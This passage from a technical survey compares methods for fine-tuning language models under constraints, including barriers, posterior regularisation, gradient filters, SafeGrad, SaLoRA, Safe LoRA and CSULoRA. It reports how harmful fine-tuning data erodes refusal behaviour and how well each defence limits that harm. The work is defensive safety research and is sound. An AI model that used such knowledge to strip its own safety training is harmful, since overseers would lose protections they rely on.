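Results were worse on Qwen3-4B, a stronger model. Its responses became 45% shorter on average over six benchmarks, but its average accuracy fell from 65.77% to 62.99%, with a drop on every benchmark. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the benchmarks closest to the training problems, it lost 2.0 and 2.7 points. Wu and colleagues do not state the values of ε and η, so readers can't tell whether these losses were within the allowed tolerance.

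Accuracy on individual problems changed even where the average held. On GSM8K, the two-stage version raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 84.43% to 84.64%. But among the problems whose answers got shorter, accuracy fell on 20.0%, rose on 24.4% and stayed the same on 55.6%. Hounie and colleagues found a similar imbalance with average constraints. Their models met the constraints by wide margins on easy examples and largely failed them on hard ones.

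Some of the 20% is probably sampling noise. Accuracy on a problem is the share of 16 attempts that succeed, and any drop counts as a fall. If an unchanged model solved a problem 90% of the time, a second set of 16 attempts would score lower than the first about 38% of the time. Accuracy fell on fewer such problems under CRT than under two other methods for shortening reasoning, ACPO (28.7%) and ThinkPrune (34.0%).

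### From accuracy to output stability

This experiment limits how much accuracy the model can lose. It does not measure whether the model gives the same answer to reworded questions, and it does not require the new model to solve the same problems as the reference. A model could meet the constraint while making different mistakes from the reference.

The switching rule would work with other measures, because it requires only an estimate of the violation from each batch and an update that reduces it. A developer could replace accuracy with the share of paraphrase pairs that receive equivalent answers, or with the share of the reference model's correct answers that the new model keeps. A final-answer check also leaves the wording free to change. In one GSM8K example, successive checkpoints gave the same correct answer in 579, 268 and then 134 tokens. A tight KL limit on the full text would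 have hindered that change.

Two difficulties would remain. An update that trained agreement between paraphrases could bring the model back within its limit by teaching it to give the same wrong answer to both, whereas CRT's accuracy updates train it to be right. Rare failures are also hard to detect in a batch. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model fails on 2% of prompts. About 27% of batches of 128 single responses would contain at most one failure, which is within the limit, and the check would miss the violation in those batches.

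### Logarithmic barriers

A barrier is a penalty that starts to act before the model reaches the limit. Write L for the task loss and C for the violation measure minus its threshold, so that the problem is to minimise L subject to C ≤ 0. The ideal penalty would be zero when C ≤ 0 and infinite otherwise, but it would give training no gradient to follow. A logarithmic barrier replaces it with a smooth curve:

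minimise L − μ · log(−C),

where μ is a positive number that sets the barrier's strength. The quantity −C is the room left before the limit. As it shrinks toward zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity and the penalty rises without bound.

Suppose at most 4% of old answers may change, with C measured in percentage points:

| Old answers changed | Room left (points) | Penalty at μ = 1 | Slope at μ = 1 | Slope at μ = 0.1 |
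|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3.9% | 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1 |
| 3.99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 | 10 |

The penalty itself grows slowly, but its slope grows quickly, and the slope is what affects the updates. Differentiating the barrier objective gives

∇L + ( μ / (−C) ) · ∇C,

which has the same form as the gradient of a Lagrangian, with μ/(−C) as the multiplier. Training settles where this implied multiplier matches the rate at which further violations would improve the task. If each extra percentage point of changed answers improves the task loss by 0.5, the model stops at 2% when μ is 1, at 3.8% when μ is 0.1 and at 3.98% when μ is 0.01. Reducing μ during training therefore lets the model use more of the allowance.

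Because the barrier is curved, it can also reach solutions that no fixed weight can reach. In the cos x problem, sin x is about 0.48 at the best allowed point when μ = 0.01, and this value approaches 0.5 as μ shrinks.

The formula is defined only inside the limit, because zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Training therefore has to start with a model that is strictly inside the limit. The reference model usually meets this condition when the limit is on change, but it may not when the limit is absolute.

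Large steps cause a similar problem. A single update may move a model from 3.9% to 4.3%, where the formula is undefined. An optimiser can prevent this by trying shorter steps until the result is feasible, but with a language model each attempt would require generating and checking a new set of responses. Even then, noise in the batch might make the check wrong in either direction.

### A relaxed barrier for language models

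Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, avoid the undefined region by replacing the steepest part of the barrier with a straight line. For a small positive number s, their barrier is

B(C) = −μ · log(−C) if C ≤ −s,

B(C) = (μ/s) · C + μ − μ · log s if C > −s.

The two pieces meet smoothly at C = −s, and the slope everywhere is μ / max(−C, s). With s set to μ², the slope never exceeds 1/μ. Training can now start outside the limit and recover from a step that crosses it.

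The relaxed version's penalty is finite beyond the limit, so it loses the barrier's main protection. Beyond the limit, it acts as an ordinary penalty with weight 1/μ. Dhillon and colleagues reduce μ from 1 to one millionth during training, which raises this weight from 1 to one million. How early the curved part matters depends on the units of C. If C is a violation rate written as a fraction and the threshold is 0.04, the room left below the threshold can never exceed 0.04, so the barrier is a straight line until μ falls below 0.2.

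By the end of training, the relaxed barrier acts almost like a switch. At the final μ, a constraint with 0.01 to spare has a weight of 0.0001, while one over its limit has a weight of a million. Dhillon and colleagues cap the size of the task and constraint gradients separately so that the large weight doesn't produce a huge update. They also flip a coin at each step to decide whether to update for the task or for the constraints. To reduce noise, they estimate how far the constraints are from their limits with a moving average over recent batches, but this average lags when the model is changing quickly.

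In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions while keeping its average response length within a set range. They tried ten ranges, some only 12.5 tokens wide, and the average on test prompts was inside the range every time. The task loss was between 0.804 and 0.811, compared with 0.805 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The limits applied only to the average, so individual responses could still fall outside the range.

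Another experiment set minimum average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both the barrier and a primal-dual method met the minimums, but the primal-dual models exceeded them by more than necessary and had a higher task loss. With both minimums set to 3, the loss was 0.814 with the barrier and 0.822 with the primal-dual method. The difference is small, but the barrier also had the lower loss in the other comparisons. Dhillon and colleagues found the learned multipliers "extremely sensitive to the choice of the learning rate", and they acknowledge that their own method is not guaranteed to converge on problems like these.

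Their method also drops the usual KL penalty, which saves memory because training no longer needs the reference model. This puts output stability at risk because the constraints then protect only the behaviour they specify. Entesari and Fazlyab apply a barrier condition to the direction of each update instead of adding a penalty to the loss. The next section covers this approach.

### Pulling the model toward a distribution that meets the limit

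Posterior regularisation, a technique from 2010, can use the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint as a training target. *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to reduce toxic output.

They assume an oracle, such as a toxicity classifier, that passes or fails each response. Let R be the probability that the model's response to a prompt passes, and let δ be the required pass rate. If R is already at least δ, the target is the model itself. Otherwise, the distribution with the smallest KL(target ‖ model) is

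target(y) = model(y) · δ/R if y passes,

target(y) = model(y) · (1 − δ)/(1 − R) if y fails.

The projection changes only how probability is divided between passing and failing responses. Changing the proportions within either group would increase the divergence without helping to meet the limit. Suppose a model gives two passing responses with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a failing one with probability 0.2. With δ = 0.95, the target probabilities are about 0.594, 0.356 and 0.05. With δ = 1, they are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

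A language model needs a target for each token, before anyone can judge the finished response. When δ = 1, the target multiplies each token's probability by the chance that a response continuing from that token will pass. If two tokens each have probability 0.5 but lead to acceptable responses 90% and 30% of the time, their target probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Calculating these chances exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so Meng and colleagues train a smaller network to estimate them. Each round of training has three steps:

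1. The current model generates responses, and the oracle labels them.
2. The smaller network learns to predict, from a partial response, whether the finished one will pass.
3. The language model trains on its task loss plus λ · KL(model ‖ target).

The nearest acceptable distribution changes as the model changes, so the rounds repeat. Another version runs all three steps at once, using results from the previous round. It was about three times as fast and worked about as well.

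Meng and colleagues set δ to 1 and describe this as a hard constraint. The target excludes every failing response, apart from errors by the smaller network. But training moves the model toward the target with a fixed weight, λ, and they note that the trained model ends up between its original distribution and the target. On prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech, a classifier labelled 23.0% of the original Llama-7B's outputs toxic. After training, about 11% still violated the constraint, compared with 12.3% for reinforcement learning and 14.4% for adjusting the output during generation. The same classifier had labelled the training responses, so the result may partly reflect its particular errors.

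Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of preserving old behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-7B to recognise toxic comments raised the average toxicity score of its own writing from 0.315 to 0.344. Fine-tuning with the projected target instead lowered the score to 0.288. The model still learned to recognise toxic comments almost as well, scoring 0.959 against 0.966 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

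Enforcing one limit also damaged other abilities. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-7B on a mixture of ToxiGen and Wikipedia text, its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 35.1 to 30.4. When they changed the target for the Wikipedia text to the original model's own distribution, MMLU recovered to 33.9 and toxic outputs rose only from 13.6% to 14.2%. A developer can therefore use different targets for behaviour that should change and behaviour that should stay the same, although here the MMLU score did not fully recover.

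### Repeated projection and reworded prompts

Later work has applied projection to other problems, often with an approximation that takes less compute. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), for instance, clusters the principles that a model writes for itself and keeps one from each cluster, instead of calculating the projection exactly.

Pres and colleagues describe how to use posterior regularisation for consistency. The model answers groups of related prompts, a filter keeps the groups whose answers satisfy the consistency rule, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on those groups. Most existing work does this once, but the process can be repeated. Pres and colleagues treat this method as a way to approach consistency, and argue that exact constraints generally have to be enforced at inference time, for example by rejecting inconsistent samples.

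Repeating the process strengthens whichever answer is already most common, even if it is wrong. In the earlier example with two wordings, if training reaches the target each time, one round raises the probability of answer A from 0.9 to about 0.988, and a second raises it to more than 0.9998.

### Targets that limit change

Some recent methods build the limit on change into the target itself. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) considers a student model that learns from a teacher. The target is the distribution closest to the teacher among those within a KL budget ρ of the student:

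minimise KL(target ‖ teacher), subject to KL(target ‖ student) ≤ ρ.

When the budget restricts the target, the solution is proportional to student^(1−α) · teacher^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and grows with the budget. Suppose the student gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A budget of 0.51 nats then produces a target of 0.5 for each answer.

Like other limits on single updates, this budget doesn't cap total drift, because it is measured from the current student. If the student reaches that target, the teacher is only 0.37 nats away, so a second round can take the student to the teacher, 1.76 nats from where it started.

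*Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) uses a frozen student instead. At each step, it sets the teacher's probability to zero for every token whose probability under the student is at or below a threshold, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. This is an exact KL projection onto the student's plausible tokens. If none of the teacher's probability remains, the unguided student supplies the next token. The projection keeps training responses close to what the student could already write, but it doesn't limit how much a permitted token's probability can rise, so with a threshold of 0.05, a token could go from 0.06 to almost 1.

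*SoFT* (2026) uses a training target that raises the probability of each demonstrated token only to a floor, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning pushes it toward 1. The rest of the probability stays with the original model's alternatives. If a demonstrated token has probability 0.1 and the floor is 0.7, the target gives a weight of 2/3 to the demonstration and 1/3 to the original distribution. The projection formula above gives the same target if "passing" means producing the demonstrated token and δ is 0.7, so this is the smallest change, in KL terms, that reaches the floor. The target applies only to contexts in the training examples, so it doesn't protect the answers to old questions that aren't among them.

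## Filtering gradients and weight updates

A barrier changes the training loss to make it harder to approach the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab leave the loss alone and correct each update instead. Their filter keeps an ordinary fine-tuning update if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise replaces it with the nearest update that does. Other methods similarly correct gradients or the total weight change after training, but they differ in what they hold fixed and how precisely.

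### The nearest permitted update

θ denotes the model's parameters, L the task loss and g the constraint function, which is negative inside the limit, zero at it and positive beyond it. The function g is the ramp surrogate for the share of safety examples that have worsened, minus the permitted share. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction u = −∇L, which lowers the task loss fastest.

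When the parameters move in a direction d, g changes at the rate ∇g · d. The filter requires

∇g · d ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive number, the gain. At the limit, g is zero and the update may not raise it. Inside the limit, −κg is positive, so g may rise, but more slowly as the room runs out. Beyond the limit, the update has to lower g.

Among all the directions that satisfy this condition, the filter takes the one closest to u:

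minimise ½‖d − u‖², subject to ∇g · d ≤ −κg.

The permitted directions all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If u is on that side, then d = u. Otherwise the shortest way to the boundary is straight along ∇g, which gives

d = u − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (∇g · u + κg) / ‖∇g‖²).

Suppose there are only two parameters, the intended direction u is (2, 1) and the constraint gradient ∇g is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the constraint. With a gain of 5, the filter gives these updates:

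| Constraint value g | Fastest permitted rise in g | λ | Filtered update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2 | 0 | (2, 1) |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (0, 1) |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | (−0.5, 1) |

The second parameter moves by the same amount in every row, because the filter removes only progress that conflicts with the constraint.

The number λ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, but the training program recalculates it from the current gradients at each step. Because λ doesn't accumulate past violations, it avoids the lag that makes primal-dual methods oscillate. In the earlier cos x problem, the switching rule kept crossing back and forth over the limit. With the same step size of 0.1 and a gain of 10, the filter raises x to the solution, π/6, and holds it there. At that point, λ is 0.58, the correct multiplier.

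### The gain and the learning rate

A training step moves the parameters by ηd, where η is the learning rate. If g changed at a constant rate along the step, its new value would be

g + η∇g · d ≤ (1 − ηκ)g.

Setting κ = 1/η makes the right-hand side zero. A step can then reach but not cross the linearised boundary, which is where the limit would lie if g had no curvature. A model already over the limit returns to that boundary in one step.

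In the example, the gain of 5 is the inverse of the learning rate, 0.2. From g = −0.1, the filtered update (0.5, 1) moves the first parameter by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which brings g to exactly zero. With the same gain, a learning rate of 0.1 would bring g only halfway to zero, to −0.05, and a learning rate of 0.4 would overshoot to g = 0.1.

Entesari and Fazlyab set the gain to the inverse of the learning rate. Their learning rate is 0.00001, so the gain is 100,000, and at g = −0.01 the permitted rise is still 1,000. In practice, the filter changes only updates that would cross the boundary, rather than slowing the model as it approaches.

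The real boundary is usually curved. Suppose g = x + y², where x and y are the two parameters, and the model starts at (0, 0). The constraint gradient there is (1, 0), so the filter returns (0, 1), as before. A step with a learning rate of 0.2 takes the model to (0, 0.2), where g is 0.04, slightly over the limit. If the intended direction is still (2, 1), the next filtered step brings g down to about 0.0004. Curvature causes small violations that the filter soon corrects, provided the steps are small and the estimates of g and its gradient are good.

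The derivation also assumes that the training program takes the step ηd. The experiments used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient, adds momentum from earlier steps and shrinks the weights slightly. If the program passes the filtered direction to AdamW as a gradient, the resulting step may break the condition. For a constraint gradient of (1, 1), the filter might return (1, −1), which leaves g unchanged to first order. If the optimiser then doubles the first entry, the step becomes (2, −1), which raises g.

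### Trust-region steps

Reinforcement-learning researchers used a similar idea before language models had safety training to protect. Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, treats the objective and the constraint as linear near the current model and limits the size of each step by its effect on the outputs. With s for the whole step, the problem is

maximise u · s, subject to g + ∇g · s ≤ 0 and ½ sᵀFs ≤ δ.

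Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's output distribution. The KL divergence caused by a step s is approximately ½ sᵀFs, and δ is the limit on it. The trust region is the set of steps within that limit.

In the two-parameter example, let F be the identity matrix and δ = 0.125, so a step can be at most 0.5 long. From g = −0.1, the best step is (0.1, 0.49). It increases the first parameter by 0.1, the most the constraint allows, and the second by as much as the length limit then permits.

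The filter measures closeness in parameters, so it treats two weight changes of the same size alike, even if one alters thousands of answers and the other alters none. A trust region measures closeness in outputs, which suits a stability limit better, but F has a row and a column for every parameter and is far too large to store for a language model. Even if F could be stored, the linear constraint and the quadratic KL term would still be approximations. The KL budget, like other limits on single updates, does not limit total drift.

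### Gradient surgery

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use a projection without a threshold. They assume that a company fine-tunes models on data from its customers, some of it harmful, and keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts. The alignment loss is KL(reference ‖ new), averaged over those prompts. Write a for its gradient. If u · a is positive, the task update would raise the alignment loss, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

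u′ = u − (u · a / ‖a‖²) a.

If there is no conflict, u′ = u. In either case, the model moves along u′ − ρa, where ρ is a fixed weight, 1 by default. With u = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and ρ = 1, the projection gives u′ = (0, 1) and the final direction is (−1, 1).

The projection alone produces the same update as the filter when the model is at the boundary, but SafeGrad applies it however far the model is from the boundary. The term −ρa then keeps pulling the model toward the reference, like the fixed penalties discussed earlier. SafeGrad doesn't let a developer specify an acceptable amount of change.

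It isn't clear how much of SafeGrad's benefit comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two loss gradients, which is negative when they conflict. It was 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, the projection removes a component 16% as long as the task gradient, and what remains is 98.7% of the original length. At −0.05, the remainder is 99.9%. Small components that always point the same way could add up over a long training run, but the pull toward the reference may account for most of the benefit.

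Their experiments don't separate the effect of the KL loss from that of the projection, because none of them used the KL loss without the projection. They do show that the choice of alignment loss matters. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of responses were harmful with the KL loss, against 31.5% with ordinary training on written refusals. The complete method worked well in their main setting, training Gemma-3-4B-IT on film-review sentiment with 5–25% harmful data. Harmful responses averaged 4.0%, against 49.4% after plain fine-tuning, and task accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

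The same idea can protect general abilities while a developer trains a model for safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, calculate one gradient for each of several small sets of general questions. They remove any component in the span of these gradients from every safety update, and recalculate the gradients at regular intervals. Their method requires the general losses to stay level, whereas the filter only stops a loss from rising too far. For an intended direction of (−2, 1) and a constraint gradient of (1, 0), the filter leaves the update unchanged because it lowers the constrained loss, while their method returns (0, 1) and loses that improvement.

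Adding their projection to the two training stages raised the average gain across safety and general benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They describe the result as first-order preservation of the chosen reference losses and guarantee nothing beyond that.

### Projecting low-rank updates

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, ΔW = BA. B and A are narrow, so they contain far fewer numbers than W. Because LoRA keeps the change separate from the original weights, a developer can restrict or edit the change directly.

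Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, restrict what the addition can do to a layer's output. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and find the main directions, U, in each layer's output. They then insert a fixed matrix,

C = I − UUᵀ,

after the trainable part, so the addition contributes CBAx instead of BAx for an input x. If U is the single direction (1, 0) and the trainable part produces (2, 1), the layer receives (0, 1).

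This is a guarantee by construction, since no values of A and B can change the layer's output along U for a given input. But directions outside U are unprotected. If an earlier layer's output changes in those directions, the next layer receives a different x and may produce a different output along U as well. A model fine-tuned with SaLoRA can therefore stop refusing even though part of each layer's response to a given input is preserved exactly.

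Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the weights after fine-tuning and need no safety data. They take the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned,

as a guide to which weight changes go with safety. For each layer, they project the learned update onto the space spanned by V and compare the result with the original update. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, they keep the projected version. About 11% of layers needed projecting in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The threshold controls which layers change, so it says nothing directly about how often the model refuses.

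When V is square, as it is for the layers adapted in Llama-2-7B, the inverse in the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, exists only if V has full rank, and then the projection equals the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report a harmfulness score of only 1.18 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5, after training on 100 harmful examples. This suggests that the matrix they computed was not the exact projection.

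The default is a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It scored better, at 1.055, but it isn't a projection. If V is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, the formula multiplies the update by 2.85 in one direction and by 0.32 in the other. It amplifies changes in the directions that alignment training altered most and shrinks the rest.

The results of both methods depend heavily on the model. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, trained two models on 20,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, and counted how often each answered a harmful request without a recognisable refusal:

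| Version | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful requests answered (%) | Gemma-3-4B: harmful requests answered (%) | Llama: instruction-following (%) | Gemma: instruction-following (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.5 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6 | 48.9 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1 | 4.0 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 54.6 | 81.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 1.4 | 79.2 | 85.8 |

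SafeLoRA almost restored the original refusal rate on Gemma but did nothing useful on Llama. SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama but made Gemma slightly worse than plain LoRA did. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used default settings for the earlier methods and a single random seed, so tuning might change the ranking. Still, there is little reason to expect a weight projection that worked on one model to work on another.

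CSULoRA, their own method, also starts from V, but it shrinks parts of the update, while the other methods remove them. It finds the main input and output directions of V and splits the update into four parts, according to whether each lies within the input directions, the output directions, both or neither. It leaves the part within both unchanged and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + w), where w is that part's sum of squares divided by the sum of squares of the unchanged part plus 5% of the total for all four parts. If the unchanged part has a sum of squares of 1 and the others have 1, 1 and 7, the divisor is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Two parts then keep 60% of their size, and the largest keeps 18%. The calculation includes no measure of harm, so the low rates in the table are a good empirical result, but the method does not enforce them.

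### What each correction holds fixed

The methods differ most in the distance between the quantity they control exactly and the behaviour a developer wants to keep:

| Method | Holds exactly | Holds only approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter | The linear condition on the computed direction, for the current batch | The constraint after the step |
| Trust-region step | The linear and quadratic conditions it solves | The constraint and the KL budget after the step |
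| SafeGrad | The projected task direction doesn't conflict with the batch's alignment gradient | The alignment loss doesn't rise |
| Projection off general-ability gradients | The update has no component along the stored gradients | The corresponding losses stay level |
| SaLoRA | A layer's output along the stored directions, for a given input | The layer's behaviour once its inputs change |
| SafeLoRA | With a true projection, the selected updates stay in the chosen weight space | No measured loss or behaviour, even to first order |

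First-order protection can wear off during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why. It supposes that safety depends mainly on a few directions in parameter space, along which small movements do a lot of damage. At first, the gradient of an unrelated task may have no component in those directions. But the task loss is curved, so its gradient changes direction as the parameters change, and training starts to drift along the sensitive ones.

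Early in training, the drift grows with the square of time t. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows with t⁴. If the model has drifted 0.01 along a direction with a curvature of 100, the damage is ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. After twice as long, the drift is 0.04 and the damage is 0.08, 16 times as much. The result assumes, among other things, that the aligned model starts out exactly optimal for the safety behaviour.

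Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and gradient filters fail because they address only the initial state. This seems too strong, because their theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, with the sensitive directions fixed at the reference model. If a method removed those directions from every update, the total movement along them would be zero, however much the task loss curved. The theory is a better objection to methods that check only the starting gradient or rely on an incomplete or outdated estimate of the sensitive directions. Entesari and Fazlyab's filter recalculates its gradient at each step and uses the current value of g, so it can reverse drift that has already done measurable damage.

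### Fine-tuning on half-harmful data

For the main test of the filter, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three instruction-tuned models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on 5,000 prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for harm. These aligned models served as the references. Entesari and Fazlyab then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news stories by topic and solving GSM8K problems. To make the test severe, they used harmful requests with harmful answers for half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples in each task.

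They ran each method with three random seeds. To measure harm, they generated responses to 700 new harmful prompts and counted those to which a classifier gave a harm probability above 0.4. The results on GSM8K, with accuracy followed by the harmful-response rate, were:

| Version | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 28.0%, 0.430 | 38.0%, 0.434 | 18.5%, 0.553 |
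| Aligned starting model | 17.0%, 0.350 | 25.0%, 0.546 | 17.5%, 0.786 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.3%, 0.637 | 30.0%, 0.681 | 35.5%, 0.894 |
| SafeGrad | 54.2%, 0.495 | 31.7%, 0.613 | 35.8%, 0.824 |
| SafeLoRA | 13.5%, 0.358 | 25.8%, 0.501 | 17.3%, 0.778 |
| Gradient filter | 26.7%, 0.360 | 32.5%, 0.548 | 26.8%, 0.794 |

The filter kept the harmful-response rate within about 0.01 of the aligned model's on all three. On Qwen-3.5-4B, it gained 9.7 points of accuracy over the aligned model, about a fifth of what plain fine-tuning gained. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that a constrained method should be compared with others that also keep harm at the reference level. That standard is fair, and the filter did well by it. SafeLoRA also kept harm low, but its accuracy on Qwen-3.5-4B ended below the starting model's. SafeGrad gained much more accuracy on that model but allowed more harm, so a developer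 with a strict limit would have to reject it.

The accuracy gain looks smaller when compared with the model before alignment. Qwen-3.5-4B solved 28.0% of the problems before alignment training and 17.0% after, so the filter mostly recovered accuracy lost in that stage. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the filter scored higher than plain fine-tuning, but plain fine-tuning did unusually badly there. Booster, a defence that changes the alignment stage, reached 59.7% accuracy on the same model, with a harmful-response rate of 0.619.

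The two classification tasks show less of a conflict. On film reviews, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 95.7% accuracy with the filter and 97.3% without it, with harmful-response rates of 0.340 and 0.546 respectively. The aligned model already scored 94.0%, so it had little room to improve. Llama had more room, and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 98.5% under the filter, with no increase in harm.

The filter's advantage also depends on how much of the data is harmful. With 5% harmful examples, Qwen-3.5-4B trained with the filter solved 39.5% of the GSM8K problems and had a harmful-response rate of 0.386. With SafeGrad, it solved 62.3% and had a rate of 0.415. Both rates were higher than the aligned model's 0.350. Many developers would accept the extra 0.029 in harmful-response rate for 23 points of accuracy. With 50% harmful examples, the filter's advantage in harmful-response rate grew to 0.135.

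SaLoRA did no better than plain fine-tuning in this comparison, with rates of 0.656 and 0.637 on Qwen-3.5-4B and GSM8K. However, the SaLoRA baseline may not be the published method. Entesari and Fazlyab describe it as removing a safety direction from the fine-tuning gradient, whereas the published method, by Li and colleagues, inserts a fixed matrix that acts on the output of the trainable part.

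### A primal-dual version of the same constraint

The filter has to calculate the constraint's gradient separately from the task's, which roughly doubles the time per step. To avoid this slowdown, Entesari and Fazlyab also tried enforcing the same constraint with an adaptive multiplier. The algorithm comes from work on unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a model. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) limited how much a model's loss could rise on the data it was meant to retain. They first trained with a fixed multiplier, then alternated single updates to the model and the multiplier.

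The primal-dual version adds the two losses before calculating a gradient, so one calculation covers both. The filter must calculate the two gradients separately because it compares them to find how far they conflict.

On Qwen-3.5-4B, the two ways of enforcing the constraint gave similar results:

| Task | Filter: accuracy, harm | Primal-dual: accuracy, harm |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.0%, 0.317 | 94.0%, 0.311 |
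| News topics | 93.0%, 0.324 | 93.5%, 0.346 |
| GSM8K | 14.0%, 0.303 | 15.5%, 0.380 |

The filter's harm score on GSM8K was 0.077 lower than the other method's, and Entesari and Fazlyab attribute this to its control of the constraint at each step. The difference is only weak evidence for the filter, because the table gives no spread across seeds and harm varied by about 0.05 between seeds in the main experiment. The filter's GSM8K result is also far from its averages in that experiment, which were 26.7% accuracy and 0.360 harm. Neither method improved on the aligned model's 17.0% accuracy in this comparison, so the GSM8K results are little evidence of which one learns more within the limit.

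### Batches of ten

Entesari and Fazlyab say the filter offers "anytime feasibility", meaning that the model stays within the limit throughout training. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, while in the experiments they estimate both from ten safety examples at a time.

If the model has become much worse on 5% of the safety examples and hasn't changed on the rest, about 60% of batches of ten would contain none of the affected examples. In those steps, the estimated constraint would look fully satisfied, and the filter would let the ordinary update through. Over 2,000 steps, the program draws each of the 5,000 safety examples only about four times on average, so many steps can pass between corrections based on any one example.

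Adding a buffer to the estimated constraint would help by making the filter act before the estimate reaches zero. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest this, but the settings they report for their experiments include no buffer. A larger batch would make the estimate more reliable but require more computation.

The accuracy estimates are also noisy. Each uses 200 test items, so a result near 27% has a standard error of about 3 points. Accuracy varied more between training runs. On Qwen-3.5-4B and GSM8K, the filter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across the three seeds, so the average has a standard error of about 6 points. The 9.7-point gain over the aligned model is therefore promising but uncertain. The filter's 2.5-point lead over plain fine-tuning on Qwen-3.5-9B is well within the noise.

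### Stored answers and generated answers

The constraint limits how far the probability of 5,000 stored safe answers can fall. The harmful-response rate is measured on the model's responses to other prompts. The probability of a stored refusal can stay nearly the same while the model becomes more likely to write something harmful, because the rest of the probability can move to worse answers.

The clearest evidence of this gap comes from a test with safer reference models. Entesari and Fazlyab replaced the ordinary alignment stage with that of Antibody, a defence designed to resist later harmful fine-tuning, and then applied their filter. The harmful-response rate rose by 0.12 to 0.22 in all nine combinations of model and task, although it should have stayed near the new reference. For Qwen-3.5-4B, the reference rate was 0.204, and after filtered fine-tuning it was 0.378 on film reviews,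 0.357 on news topics and 0.347 on GSM8K.

They suggest that probabilities on the stored answers don't capture all of the extra safety, and that the settings, chosen for the earlier reference, may need tightening. They report no final values of g, so training may also have failed to meet the constraint. On GSM8K, the combination had the lowest harm of any fine-tuned model on all three backbones, but it did not preserve the reference's harmful-response rate on any of them.

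On Qwen-3.5-9B, the share of responses above the harm threshold barely changed from the aligned model's, but the 90th percentile of the harm probability rose from 0.781 to between 0.822 and 0.857, depending on the task. This increase matters because the method is meant to control the tail. Entesari and Fazlyab propose, as future work, scoring the model's own responses during training, which would bring the constraint closer to what users see.

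### Preserving a harmful reference

The alignment stage raised the harmful-response rate on two of the three models, from 0.434 to 0.546 on Qwen-3.5-9B and from 0.553 to 0.786 on Llama-3.1-8B, even though the training data consisted of answers labelled safe. Entesari and Fazlyab don't explain the increase. On Qwen-3.5-4B, the rate fell from 0.430 to 0.350.

The filter then kept each model close to its reference, as its constraint required. After fine-tuning on film reviews, Qwen-3.5-9B had a rate of 0.539 and Llama, as noted earlier, stayed near its reference's rate. Both rates were well above their levels before alignment. Plain fine-tuning was worse, at 0.670 for Qwen and 0.910 for Llama, so the filter did prevent further damage. But a developer who compared only the filtered and plain fine-tuning results would miss the harm that alignment had added.

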